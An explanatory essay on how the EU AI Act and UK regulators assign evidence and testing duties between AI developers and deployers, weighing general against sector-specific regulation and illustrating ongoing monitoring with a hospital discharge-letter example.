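The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this division of work into law. It defines a provider as the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results and give this documentation to regulators on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information must include the model's intended tasks and the kinds of data used to train it, but need not include its score on each test question. A company that wants to build a tool for discharge letters may therefore have to negotiate for those scores. Providers of the most powerful models must also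 test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

For high-risk uses, the Act requires evidence more specific to the target setting. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The test data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and known limits in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, ensure that any input data it controls are suitable, and monitor the system's performance.

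The EU AI Act classes a use of AI as high-risk if it is on the Act's own list, which includes hiring and the triage of emergency patients. It also classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and existing product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Many medical devices fall into this group. The body that assesses the device also checks the AI requirements, so the maker doesn't need a separate procedure. For cars and aircraft, the Act works mostly through the industries' own safety laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws.

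A deployer can become a provider. For example, a hospital that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would take on the provider's duties and have to produce the evidence itself.

The Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover any of the three buyers' planned uses. Software that only drafts discharge letters is unlikely to count as a medical device, although software that recommends doses might count as one. The Act lists legal research tools for judges, but not those for law firms. It also lists AI that helps operate road traffic safely, but a tool for checking bridge calculations is not part of that operation. The buyers would benefit from the duties on general-purpose models, but beyond those they would have to rely on contracts, professional rules and their own tests.

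An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
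| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital that buys a triage system in 2026 therefore can't yet rely on the Act to make the vendor supply the evidence for a high-risk use, though medical device law may still require some of it.

### The United Kingdom's regulators and the call for a single one

The United Kingdom has no equivalent act. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper defended this arrangement. He wants existing regulators to adopt shared principles and weigh them against their duties to support growth and innovation.

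Existing law can affect what developers tell their customers. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies to AI, and Meta made its terms fairer. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* adds that the authority expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks and limitations, because suppliers know more about the agent than consumers do. But clear terms are not evidence that the agent works well in a particular job.

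In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a different system. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused" and finds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, existing laws apply mainly when someone puts an AI system to use, and regulators have no power to test it before release or block it.

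The human rights committee wants a comprehensive AI bill and a new regulator. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Much of the evidence from the committee's inquiry is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. It supports stronger duties on developers but is little help in judging whether a benchmark score predicts performance in a hospital. Even on privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that it didn't consider the problems "insurmountable under the current legislation".

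In its response, the government did not commit to a dedicated bill or a statutory oversight body, and said it would keep the current framework under review. A second committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, has since proposed a regulator that could require independent verification of developers' safety claims. In late November 2026, the Prime Minister called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He offered companies help from the AI Security Institute, which can still test their models only if they cooperate.

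### General rules or sector rules

A general rule makes most sense for evidence that only the developer has. If an update made a model ignore the last page of long documents, one test before release could protect hospitals, law firms and engineering offices. Without that test, each would have to discover the fault separately, and a small law firm might discover it only after filing a defective brief. A general regulator could also demand notice of updates and detailed test results, which a single customer may be too small to obtain.

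However, a central regulator may not understand how people use the system. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Brabners, warns that such a regulator could lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and legal services and impose the same approach on all of them. The regulator's approval could also do harm if hospitals took it as proof that the system was fit for their patients. The regulator could reduce this danger by stating which version, tasks and conditions its tests covered.

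The argument for sector rules is that the consequences of an error depend on how the AI is used. A missing sentence may be harmless in a summary for a lawyer who will read the original, but fatal in a letter about a patient's allergy. A medical regulator knows which omissions matter and what happens to patients as a result. Microsoft Research's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) supports this view with expert studies of eight other fields. In genome editing and nanoscience, experts found it hard to set risk limits in the abstract and easier to assess risks once they knew the application. Microsoft sells AI systems and may benefit from flexible rules, but independent experts wrote the case studies.

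Knowing a sector doesn't give a regulator access to the model. A medical regulator may know which dosing errors to look for and still be unable to find out what changed in the latest update. Some uses also aren't clearly covered by any one regulator, and regulators told MPs that they needed more money and closer cooperation. These are good reasons for a general duty on developers to share information, but they don't show that one body should decide what error rate is acceptable in every field. The Joint Committee's proposal could accommodate this division of responsibility, since the duties it proposes vary with role and risk.

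Lawmakers also have to decide when testing should happen. Microsoft Research found that aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before use, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity testing and bank stress tests are more adaptive, and may serve mainly to reveal risks rather than trigger enforcement. The experts also thought that the emphasis on testing drugs before approval may lead to weaker monitoring afterwards.

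AI systems need testing both before and during use, because a hospital shouldn't learn about dangerous errors by harming patients, and tests before use can't cover later versions or new kinds of patient. The hospital could test the system on old letters first, then have a doctor closely check 50 randomly chosen new ones each month. If the doctor found no serious errors in a year's 600 letters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.5 per cent (3/600). If the vendor replaced the model in November, only the December letters would be direct evidence about the new version, and finding no serious errors in those 50 would give an upper bound of about 6 per cent.
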